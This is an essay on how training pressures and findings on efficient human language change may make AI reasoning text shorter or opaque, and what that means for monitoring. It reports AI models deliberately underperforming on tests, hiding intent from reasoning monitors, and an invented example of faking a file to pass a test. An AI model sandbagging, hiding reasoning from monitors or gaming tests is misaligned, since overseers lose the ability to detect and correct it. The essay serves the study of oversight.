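# What research on efficient language change predicts for the reasoning text of AI models

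## Reasoning text and the training that shapes it

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes for its own use before it gives an answer. A model working on a math problem may write thousands of words, mostly false starts and checks, and then present a two-line solution. Developers read this text, often with the help of a second model, to see what the model is doing and to catch misconduct such as cheating on a test. This monitoring only works as long as people can follow the text.

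Much reasoning text is ordinary prose, but some has become terse or odd. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen cites the phrase "synergy customizing illusions" from a trace (one run of reasoning text) by OpenAI's model o3. Telegrams, private notes, trade jargon and the speech of isolated communities also became short, opaque to outsiders, or both. Linguists have studied why, and their findings may help predict what will happen to reasoning text. Shortness and opacity need separate predictions because either can occur without the other.

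### Tokens, pretraining and written steps

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is often a common word or a piece of a rarer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and uses those probabilities to draw one token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its vocabulary, its grammar and a strong tendency to use words as people do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call that tendency a "natural language prior" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

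Written reasoning came later, and users were the first to discover it. Andresen recounts that in late 2020, anonymous posters on the forum 4chan noticed that the model GPT-3 solved problems it had failed before if they asked it to show its work. Andresen explains the effect with the example of multiplying 8,734 by 6,892. Someone doing this mentally has to remember 17,468 (the first number times 2) while working out 786,060 (the first number times 90), and soon loses track. On paper, they can write down each intermediate result instead of having to remember it.

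Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information upward through a stack of layers each time they produce a token. Korbak and colleagues point out that in the standard design, a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only through a written token. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, so on hard problems the text must contain information that the model uses. People may not be able to decode that information, however. Korbak and colleagues accept that tokens could come to carry quite different meanings, and they rely on habits learned in pretraining to make this unlikely by default.

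Some designs relax the constraint by using "latent" reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as internal vectors (long lists of numbers) without writing anything down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers more than once. Latent reasoning has no words to shorten or to drift in meaning, so theories of language change don't apply to it, and it is not discussed further here.

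### Reward for the outcome

Asking a model to show its work improves its answers somewhat. Training it to reason improves them far more. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with such training to mid-2023; Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm, group relative policy optimization, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied it to long reasoning. One round of this outcome-based reinforcement learning runs as follows:

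1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per round.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a score. It does not judge the reasoning.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that every token of an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely in its context, and every token of an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

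DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way for 10,400 rounds, without first showing it any examples of reasoning. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the correct tags. The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As its reasoning text grew steadily longer, it also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

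Long text costs money and time, so many developers add a length penalty, a deduction that grows with the number of tokens. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus 0.0002 for each token, and that the model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Right | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
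| Wrong | 500 | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.2 | −0.55 | −1.09 |

The mean reward is 0.35. The standard deviation is about 0.50, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared differences by the number of attempts. Without the penalty, the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1. The penalty shifts them only slightly, so training still favours the correct attempts.

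The same penalty has a much larger effect on a problem that the model has already mastered. If all four attempts are right, two in 500 tokens and two in 1,000, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is only 0.05. The short attempts have an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1. Training therefore discourages a correct answer in 1,000 tokens as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer if there were no length penalty. This makes the push toward brevity strongest on easy problems. By the same arithmetic, if all four attempts fail, the algorithm reinforces the shorter failures. The usual formula, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out, avoids reinforcing short failures by applying the length penalty only to correct answers.

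Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If a 500-token solution contains the one substitution that solves the problem and also a stray "hmm", the algorithm applies 1.09 to both, because it doesn't track which tokens led to the solution. Over many attempts, the updates to an idle word tend to cancel if the word appears as often in failures as in successes. A word that happens to accompany success becomes more common, and such spandrels may account for some of the strangeness of reasoning text. The length penalty works against them only weakly, since a hundred idle tokens lower the reward by 0.02. It applies equally to phrases that only an outsider needs, such as a reminder of what a symbol stands for.

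How much a length penalty shortens the reasoning text, and how much it affects accuracy, depends on the size of the penalty and on the model. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), training with a penalty on the whole attempt cut a small model's average reasoning from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 across six benchmarks, with almost no change in average accuracy (42.3% before, 42.6% after). *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a harsher penalty to a model whose solutions were already short. The reward had the same form as in the worked example, but the penalty was 0.005 per token, 25 times as high. The model's solutions to school arithmetic problems shrank from an average of 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By these figures, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty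 outweighed the loss of correct answers. Neither experiment tested whether the remaining words were harder to follow.

### What else acts on the wording

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not constrain the wording of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, where they measure drift as the statistical distance between human language and the model's text. The expected reward depends only on how often the model reaches the right answer, so its reasoning can drift without limit as long as its answers remain as accurate. The theorem shows that the reward permits drift but, as Sullivan and Koller stress, not that drift will occur. In practice, several other factors also affect the text.

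A model's starting point may affect whether its reasoning text drifts away from ordinary language. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes now and then, and a freshly pretrained model writes like its human sources. Sullivan and Koller suspect that the text drifts when the habits learned in pretraining are not enough to solve the task. They trained three small models on school mathematics. The one that could already solve many of the problems kept its reasoning about as readable as a copy trained on written examples, while the other two became harder for outside models to follow than their copies. This fits the hypothesis, but only one model supports the idea that reasoning stays readable when the existing habits are enough.

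Developers can also penalise a model for diverging from a frozen earlier version of itself, called the reference. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler distance measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for each token as roughly β × (log of the token's probability in the current model − log of its probability in the reference), where β is a coefficient that the developer picks. If the reference would write a token 1% of the time and the current model writes it 50% of the time, the difference in logarithms is about 3.9. With β at 0.001, DeepSeek-R1's value, the penalty is 0.0039, about the same as the penalty for twenty tokens in the worked example. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, which makes the KL penalty forty times as large.

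The KL penalty has proved to be a weak safeguard for readability. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, drops it on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Others keep the penalty but change the reference model from which it measures drift. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, and DeepSeek did so every 400 rounds. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counts earlier drift, so it slows change but doesn't limit the total. Even a fixed reference may not help much. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), models trained first on human examples and then with a KL penalty still exploited loopholes in a number puzzle more than 96% of the time, because undesirable output can stay close to the reference at each token.

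Fine-tuning on example traces directly trains the wording. The model learns to predict each token of a worked solution, much as in pretraining, so different phrasing counts as an error even when the answer is right. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training, unlike outcome reward, keeps drift below a fixed limit. DeepSeek used it to fix the faults of R1-Zero. Its staff collected R1-Zero's correct and readable traces, had annotators rewrite some in a conversational style, prompted another model to rewrite more in that style, and checked the results by hand. They used a few thousand such traces as the starting point for DeepSeek-R1. According to a survey of published recipes, *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, nearly all developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) begin in a similar way, and the makers of Qwen3 discarded incomprehensible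 traces at this stage. Some of the clarity of today's reasoning text therefore comes from editing. Outcome-based training usually follows, and the limit on drift does not apply there.

Editing of this kind often involves fine-tuning one model on the reasoning text of an earlier one. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct traces from a version of R1 partway through training and used them for a further round of fine-tuning. Because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", it removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Filters like these catch visible disorder but would probably miss a familiar word used in a private sense in a tidy English sentence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, who had no inside data, conjectures that some of o3's odd habits reached OpenAI's later models this way,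 on the grounds that almost every o3 trace contained some oddity and no filter could have produced a clean set. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats model-generated data as an influence on how well the text serves a monitor, along with pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning.

"Outcome-based" is a simplification for many real models, because the reward sometimes depends on the reasoning text too. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and its reward model for harmlessness read the reasoning along with the answer. Developers can also let the reasoning affect the reward by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI training runs in which the scoring models could see the reasoning, and notes that Anthropic had made the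 same error. Korbak and colleagues add that even a grader that sees only answers has some influence on the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

### The question for linguistics

Andresen compares this with the history of English. Over a thousand years, the Old English word *gesælig*, which meant something like "blessed", became "silly". On this account, speakers shorten and repurpose words all the time, but the need to be understood by listeners slows the change and forces repairs. When English lost the endings that marked subject and object, fixed word order came to mark them instead. Andresen argues that reasoning text has no such listener, so it should drift much faster. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, draw a similar contrast for the text that models address to users. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing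 has become harder to read. This is why*, quotes them as saying that human language is "optimized for successful communication" and AI text increasingly for other goals.

The argument is plausible but hasty. Reasoning text does have one reader, the model that wrote it, and that reader learned its language from people. Human languages became opaque under particular pressures, not merely because there was no listener, so the prediction depends on which of those pressures are present in training. Some clearly are. A length penalty discourages extra words, as telegraph companies' per-word charges did, and a model rereads its own text much as people reread their own notes. Training a new model on an earlier model's traces passes on the earlier model's habits, somewhat as children learn language from their elders. It is less clear whether anything in training corresponds to the isolation of a small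 community, or to the repeated exchanges in which colleagues settle on a shorthand.

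## What makes a text opaque, and how opaque reasoning text is now

Whether a text is opaque depends on the reader. A pharmacist can read a prescription that baffles the patient. For reasoning text, the readers who matter are outsiders, meaning people or models that don't share the writer's history, memory or training. Legibility is how well an outsider can follow the text.

Legibility is easy to confuse with faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely the reasoning text reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect from the text what the model is doing, such as cheating on a test. A finding about one of these properties is weak evidence about the others.

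### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. The model chooses D because of the remark, but its reasoning text only argues against A, B and C. The argument is easy to follow, but a reader who trusts it will be wrong about why the model chose D. The text is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor looking for undue influence would miss the effect of the remark. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use hints of this kind to test monitors. They compare the model's answers with and without the hint to estimate how often it changed the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

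Real models also leave things out of readable text. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a safety report published with the models) reports evidence from Mythos 5's internal activity that it sometimes takes account of how its work will be graded. The model almost never writes this down.

It can be hard to tell which parts of a readable text mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step contributed to the answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the wording alone. This method worked reasonably well for wrong answers but hardly at all for right ones.

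Conversely, ugly text can be informative. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, the prompt includes a warning that the model will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One trace contains the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Despite the clipped style, this is plain evidence that the model is failing on purpose.

Monitorability also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful text in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. A text can also be useful without being faithful. If a model writes that it will cheat but gives a false reason, a monitor can still catch it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), however, includes faithfulness in its definition of monitorability, although its main score is the one that Guan and colleagues use.

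### Four kinds of opacity

An outsider can fail to understand a text for at least four reasons. The invented examples below all have the same intended meaning: a test is failing because a file is missing, and the model will create a fake file to make the test pass.

| Kind of opacity | Example | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | Test fails, no file. Fake one, pass. | Enough context to fill the gaps |
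| Unknown terms | Test fails on F7, so K-stub it. | Definitions of "F7" and "K-stub" |
| Changed meanings | The test needs a file, so I will document one. | The knowledge that "document" now means "fake" |
| No recoverable content | File file marigold onward the. | Nothing would help |

Omitting words shortens a text by definition, but a text can be any length if its words have changed meaning or it has no content. Counting tokens therefore can't detect either problem.

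Readers easily notice gaps and unknown terms and know to be careful, but nothing alerts them when a word's meaning has changed. A monitor would probably mistake "document one" for good practice and not flag it.

Readers can't easily tell unknown terms from empty text, because a strange word may have a precise meaning for the model or none at all. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its reasoning text shrank drastically, and some of it eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". The researchers think a hidden code is unlikely but can't fully rule it out. o3's "synergy customizing illusions" is also hard to judge. Every word in it is ordinary English, but the meanings may have changed or the phrase may be empty.

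An investigator can look for a pattern in when a strange word occurs, or remove a strange passage and see whether the model's answers get worse.

### Grading legibility

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, took the second approach in a comparison of 14 models. Jose had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the legibility of each trace, with higher scores for less legible text. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in the final answer. Claude models were notably more legible. Larger models tended to write less legibly than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions produced less legible text.

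To test whether the illegible text helped the model reach its answer, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the discarded text had contributed something. But the cut also removed all later text, legible or not, and stopping a model halfway through a clear argument would also lower accuracy. Separating the two effects would require cutting legible traces equally early.

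In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of R1 with the same code but a different provider, and could not reproduce Jose's scores. Many companies host copies of R1, which is an open-weight model. Jose used Targon, and nostalgebraist used Novita. In the test, R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, three times each and without the usual answer choices.

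| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's copy wrote more clearly and also answered more questions correctly, which suggests that something was wrong with Targon's copy. The accuracy gap was widest on the questions where Targon's traces were least clear. On questions where those traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

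Jose found this convincing and accepted, in a reply to the post, that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also passed on a complaint that the grader had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning with open models and also questions using models as judges.

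The two writers disagreed less than it seemed about whether illegible text is useful. Jose's truncation test compares it with no text, while nostalgebraist's repeat compares it with legible text from what should be the same model. Both writers accept that illegible reasoning could be better than nothing and still worse than a clear version. Jose had also collected 100 traces for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correct answers. More legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others.

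A single score covers all four kinds of opacity, which is part of the difficulty. A clipped but recoverable note and a string of random words can both get a high score, though only the note contains anything to recover. A fluent sentence with a changed meaning would probably get a low score. Jose's remaining findings on open models rest largely on R1-Zero, which DeepSeek itself described as hard to read, and on QwQ. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the provider, but is not confident.

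Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study how legible reasoning text is to weaker models, which have to follow a stronger model's text to monitor it or learn from it. The best-performing models wrote some of the least legible traces. A weaker model can also get lost because the argument is difficult, so this result doesn't prove that the stronger models' language has decayed. The study also found that reward models, which developers use to score a model's output in training, do not inherently favour legible text, so developers can't rely on such reward models to keep reasoning readable as a side effect.

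### Reports on the newest models

Models released in 2026 provide better evidence of terse and strange reasoning text, because their developers can examine it without depending on an outside host. Anthropic reports that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models. The harder passages are usually telegraphic and full of jargon, and rarely, one is almost completely illegible.

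The worst examples come from training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the reinforcement learning process. Older Claude models summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts. They found illegible reasoning during long runs in a few training environments (sets of tasks the model practises on), where the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

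A card puzzle produced the most extreme cases. Near the end of training, the model would begin the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. The excerpt Anthropic published looks like noise at first, because hyphens join the words into long chains, arrows point backwards, and rows of skull symbols interrupt the text.

A patient reader can decode some of it, though. "J♦-celled" seems to mean that the jack of diamonds has gone into a holding cell. The model also writes {6♠}+2, then {6♠ 9♥}+1, then {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL, which looks like a count of three cells filling up. Skulls tend to appear after plans that need more room than there is. Ordinary words such as "seat", "dig" and "drains" appear to stand for particular moves or positions. The passage combines missing words, unknown terms and changed meanings. An outsider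 who could see the cards would understand more of it, but a few stretches, such as "F-F-F-F-F", may have no content.

The model could still write ordinary English, and it typically switched back to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. Denser text also did not make the finished model better at hiding its intentions. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task unnoticed, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding them from a monitor that read its reasoning.

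Anthropic's review was well suited to finding obvious gibberish but less likely to catch changes in meaning. The summarising models were also earlier Claude models, so they may share some of Mythos 5's tendencies and be able to interpret passages that a person could not.

OpenAI's next major model showed a similar change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, more so than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its testers could generally understand the text, but unclear phrases had become more frequent. They expect that some of these phrases, though not all, would make sense to someone with the right context, such as knowledge of the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules for the model.

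AISI's summary describes this change without giving a score, so its size is unclear. The testers looked only at single exchanges, but they also have preliminary evidence that Astra writes less legibly in the later turns of longer tasks. That would fit Anthropic's finding that the worst text came from long runs.

Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Full-context monitors see the model's actions and answers as well as its reasoning.

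Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes, so we should not attribute this fall to strange wording. When AISI asked each model to obey a constraint on its reasoning, Astra complied on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. OpenAI then told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors and fewer than 11% of Astra's. When the prompt only mentioned that a monitor was reading, OpenAI saw no covert obfuscation from Astra.

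A model can evade a monitor this way while still writing clearly, by leaving out the incriminating sentences. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one test, the model had to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem while working on a programming task, and a full-context monitor always noticed the mathematics.

### What a monitor can recover

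Monitorability scores measure a reader's success directly, regardless of how pleasant the text is to read. Guan and colleagues multiply the share of cases with a given behaviour that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

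The score covers three kinds of test. Some plant a hint or other influence in the prompt. Others use problems with only a few known solutions and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. The rest check for behaviour that can be established from the outcome, such as cheating by a model that passes a programming test no honest solution could pass. If strange wording hid information that a monitor needed for any of these judgements, the score should drop.

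By this measure, o3's odd vocabulary did less harm than its appearance suggests. Guan and colleagues compared models on the tests that require no tools, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than o3 and every other model, even though Jose had found Claude models notably legible. Legible text was evidently not enough to make a model's behaviour easy to predict.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge. All the monitors were OpenAI models, and they may share grammar or habits with o3. If so, a person or another company's model might have learned less from o3's text. The tests also cover only selected behaviours, so a monitor could score highly even if nobody understands some passages, as long as those passages are irrelevant to the questions it has to answer.

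Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then largely levelled off, although it dipped notably in the middle of the Codex Max run. The changes mostly followed the length of the reasoning text, and longer text was easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) cautions that two runs cannot rule out a decline at much larger scales.

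Xiong and colleagues studied this early improvement by training two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on different mixtures of subjects. They rewarded the models only for correct answers and format. The table shows the gains in monitorability score on some of their tests, averaged over the two models.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
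|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best score that each model reached in its first 300 steps, which inflates them somewhat. Even so, the improvement clearly depended on the training data. It did not simply result from greater ability, since better performance on a subject often went with lower monitorability. Training the larger model on science made it considerably harder to monitor on programming questions.

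It is not clear that the reasoning text became more informative. As monitorability rose, the models' output became more predictable, and their answers drew more on the prompt and less on the reasoning text. Most of the tests plant a hint in the prompt, so a model that relies more on its prompt may score better for that reason alone. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They altered the end of a piece of reasoning, for instance by swapping its conclusion, and checked whether the final answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the monitorability score for the larger model on most tasks, but less consistently for the smaller one.

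*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitorability falls when the reward fails to capture what the developers want. An early gain in a well-designed experiment may therefore not carry over to training where the reward has loopholes.

Xiong and colleagues also varied how much text the smaller model could write while it trained on mathematics. In this small experiment, the model's average monitorability score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, though the model trained with the tightest limit performed slightly worse. Guan and colleagues had found that a model is easier to monitor when it reasons at greater length, but they varied how much a model wrote after it had been trained.

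## Why frequent and predictable words get shorter

Longer reasoning text is usually easier to monitor, so it matters how a text becomes short. The best-established finding on brevity in human language is that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be, as the linguist George Kingsley Zipf pointed out in 1935. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, illustrate this with a 450-million-word collection of English, in which "the" ranks 1st by frequency, "have" 8th, "because" 89th, "information" 315th and "administration" 636th. According to *On the physical origin of linguistic laws and lognormality in speech*, researchers have confirmed this law of abbreviation in written texts from almost a thousand languages.

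Languages follow the law only partly. *The optimality of word lengths* (Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz et al., 2026) compares the average word length in real texts with two alternatives. One assigns the existing lengths to words at random, and the other assigns them in order, with the shortest going to the most frequent word. If the random assignment averaged 8 letters per word, the ordered one 3 and the real language 4.7, the language would save 3.3 of a possible 5 letters, a score of 66%. Real languages averaged 62% or 67%, depending on the collection of texts, and 65% when the researchers measured spoken duration instead of letters.

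Zipf's explanation was the principle of least effort, a compromise between speaker and listener. Speakers would save the most effort by using a few very short words for everything, but listeners need different words for different things. The English alphabet allows only 26 one-letter strings and 676 two-letter ones, so most meanings need longer words. The best compromise is to give the short words to the meanings that come up most. For example, people who often talk about refrigerators can shorten the word to "fridge", but they can't use the even shorter "oven" because it already means something else.

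Shortening of this kind can hide a word's origin without making the word hard to understand. Kanwal and colleagues mention "bus" (from "omnibus"), "wig" (from "periwig") and "pants" (from "pantaloons"). Most speakers learn these as ordinary words without knowing the long forms.

### Surprisal, entropy and the shortest code

Information theory describes the compromise mathematically. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal across words, weighted by probability.

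Suppose that a language has only four words, and that someone wants to write them in 0s and 1s.

| Word | Probability | Surprisal | Equal-length code | Variable-length code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 11 | 111 |

The equal-length code always takes 2 digits per word. The variable-length code takes ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits on average, although two of its words are longer. It needs no spaces because no word begins with another word, so 010110 can only mean A, B, C. The entropy of this language is also 1.75 bits, and no unambiguous code has a lower average. Reversing the lengths, with three digits for A and B, two for C and one for D, would raise the average to 2.625.

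These probabilities ignore context. If the preceding words raise D's probability to 1/2, its surprisal falls from 3 bits to 1, and a code designed for that context could represent it with one digit. Human words mostly keep the same form wherever they occur, so their length could depend on how often people use them overall or on how predictable they usually are in context.

### Frequency or predictability

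Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson argued in *Word lengths are optimized for efficient communication* (2011) that a word's predictability explains its length better than its frequency does. Using web text in 11 European languages, they estimated how predictable each word was from the few words before it. For example, "eat" is easy to guess in "you are what you eat", while "contagious" is hard to guess in "you are contagious". MIT News reported that a word's average surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable it is in context, accounted for about 10% of the variation in length, roughly three times as much as frequency did. In English, surprisal accounted for 9% and frequency for 1%.

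The three researchers saw this as a refinement of Zipf's idea. In *Reply to Reilly and Kean* (2011), they suggested that people shorten words that convey little information, such as "examination" and "advertisement", and leave informative ones long. They also found that English verbs and abstract nouns were longer than concrete nouns, averaging 7.24 letters compared with 5.99, and had higher surprisal.

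Later work has mostly favoured Zipf's original version. Meylan and Griffiths (2021), in *The Challenges of Large-Scale, Web-Based Language Datasets*, noticed that many of the "words" in the 2011 analysis were noise from web text, such as "hahaha" in the English list and the English word "tortoise" in the Romanian list. When they kept only words found in a dictionary, predictability predicted length better than frequency did in only two of the 11 languages, English and French. Frequency was significantly better in five.

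*Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2023) replaced the simple word counts behind earlier estimates of predictability with neural language models. Across 13 languages, frequency predicted word length better than surprisal did, and surprisal estimates from better language models predicted length less well. The paper also corrected a flaw in the original mathematics, but the predictability account still did worse than frequency. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) fixed a common error in calculating a word's probability from those of its tokens, which weakened the predictability account further.

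Predictability seems to affect which form of a word people choose. Meylan and Griffiths cite an experiment in which people preferred short forms, such as "rhino" for "rhinoceros", when the context made the word easy to guess. In *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*, Kanwal and colleagues found a similar preference with invented words. This effect on word choice is the more relevant one for reasoning text, because reinforcement learning changes which tokens a model chooses in a given context but doesn't change the list of available tokens.

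### Random typing and the word "zop"

The psychologist George Miller objected in 1957 that the law of abbreviation would arise "without appeal to least effort", as *Modelling Zipfian Distributions in Language* quotes him. A monkey typing at random would produce the same pattern. If its typewriter has 26 letters and a space bar, and it hits every key equally often, the chance that its next word is "a" is 1/27 × 1/27, because it must type the letter and then a space. The chance of "at" is 1/27 × 1/27 × 1/27. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, so shorter words are more frequent even though the monkey isn't trying to save effort.

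Petrini and colleagues reject random typing as a baseline for two reasons. People don't produce words by stringing letters together at random, and random typing has been shown mathematically to be an optimal code, so it poorly represents a language without optimisation. Both reasons are fair, but they don't show that real speakers shorten words to save effort. Texts alone can't easily show that either, because several causes could produce the same pattern.

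Kanwal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They taught 124 people names for two alien plants, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. Each plant had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". Participants then named the plants under one of four conditions, choosing between the long and short names.

| A partner had to identify the plant | Long names took longer to send | What most participants did |
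|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Zop" for the common plant, the long name for the rare one |
| Yes | No | Long names for both |
| No | Yes | "Zop" for both |
| No | No | Mainly long names, with some use of "zop" for the common plant |

In the conditions where name length mattered, participants had to hold down a mouse button while the letters appeared one every 1.2 seconds, so "zop" took 3.6 seconds and "zopekil" took 8.4. Participants who also had a partner competed for a bonus for speed and correct guesses. Using "zop" only for the common plant cut the average name length from 7 letters to 4 without creating ambiguity.

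Repetition alone did not produce the short names. Under both pressures, the common plant's name got shorter as the game went on, while the rare plant's name stayed about the same length. About a third of the participants under both pressures did not settle on the best arrangement, and some used "zop" for the rare plant. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that an early accident became a habit that was hard to change.

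This result answers Miller, within the limits of a three-word language, by showing that pressures for speed and accuracy are together enough to produce the law. Without a penalty for length, there is no reason to expect the law, and neural networks trained to exchange messages without such a penalty have even given frequent meanings the longest messages.

Most of the players who had no partner and competed for a bonus on speed alone called everything "zop". Their situation resembles that of a model with a length penalty and no outside reader, except that a reasoning model has to use what it has written, and it loses reward if it confuses two things and gets the wrong answer. A length penalty combined with a reward for correct answers therefore creates pressure for both brevity and accuracy. But the pressure for accuracy protects only the distinctions that the model itself needs. Someone who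 had missed the training phase would not know what "zop" meant, and the experiment similarly gives no reason to expect that an outsider could follow a model's shortened reasoning.

### Spreading information evenly

The same reasoning applies to whole words that a speaker may include or leave out. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers try to spread information evenly, because a sudden burst is hard to process and a long stretch of predictable words wastes time. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give a standard formula for the effort of processing a sentence:

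effort = (sum of each word's surprisal raised to the power k) + c × (number of words)

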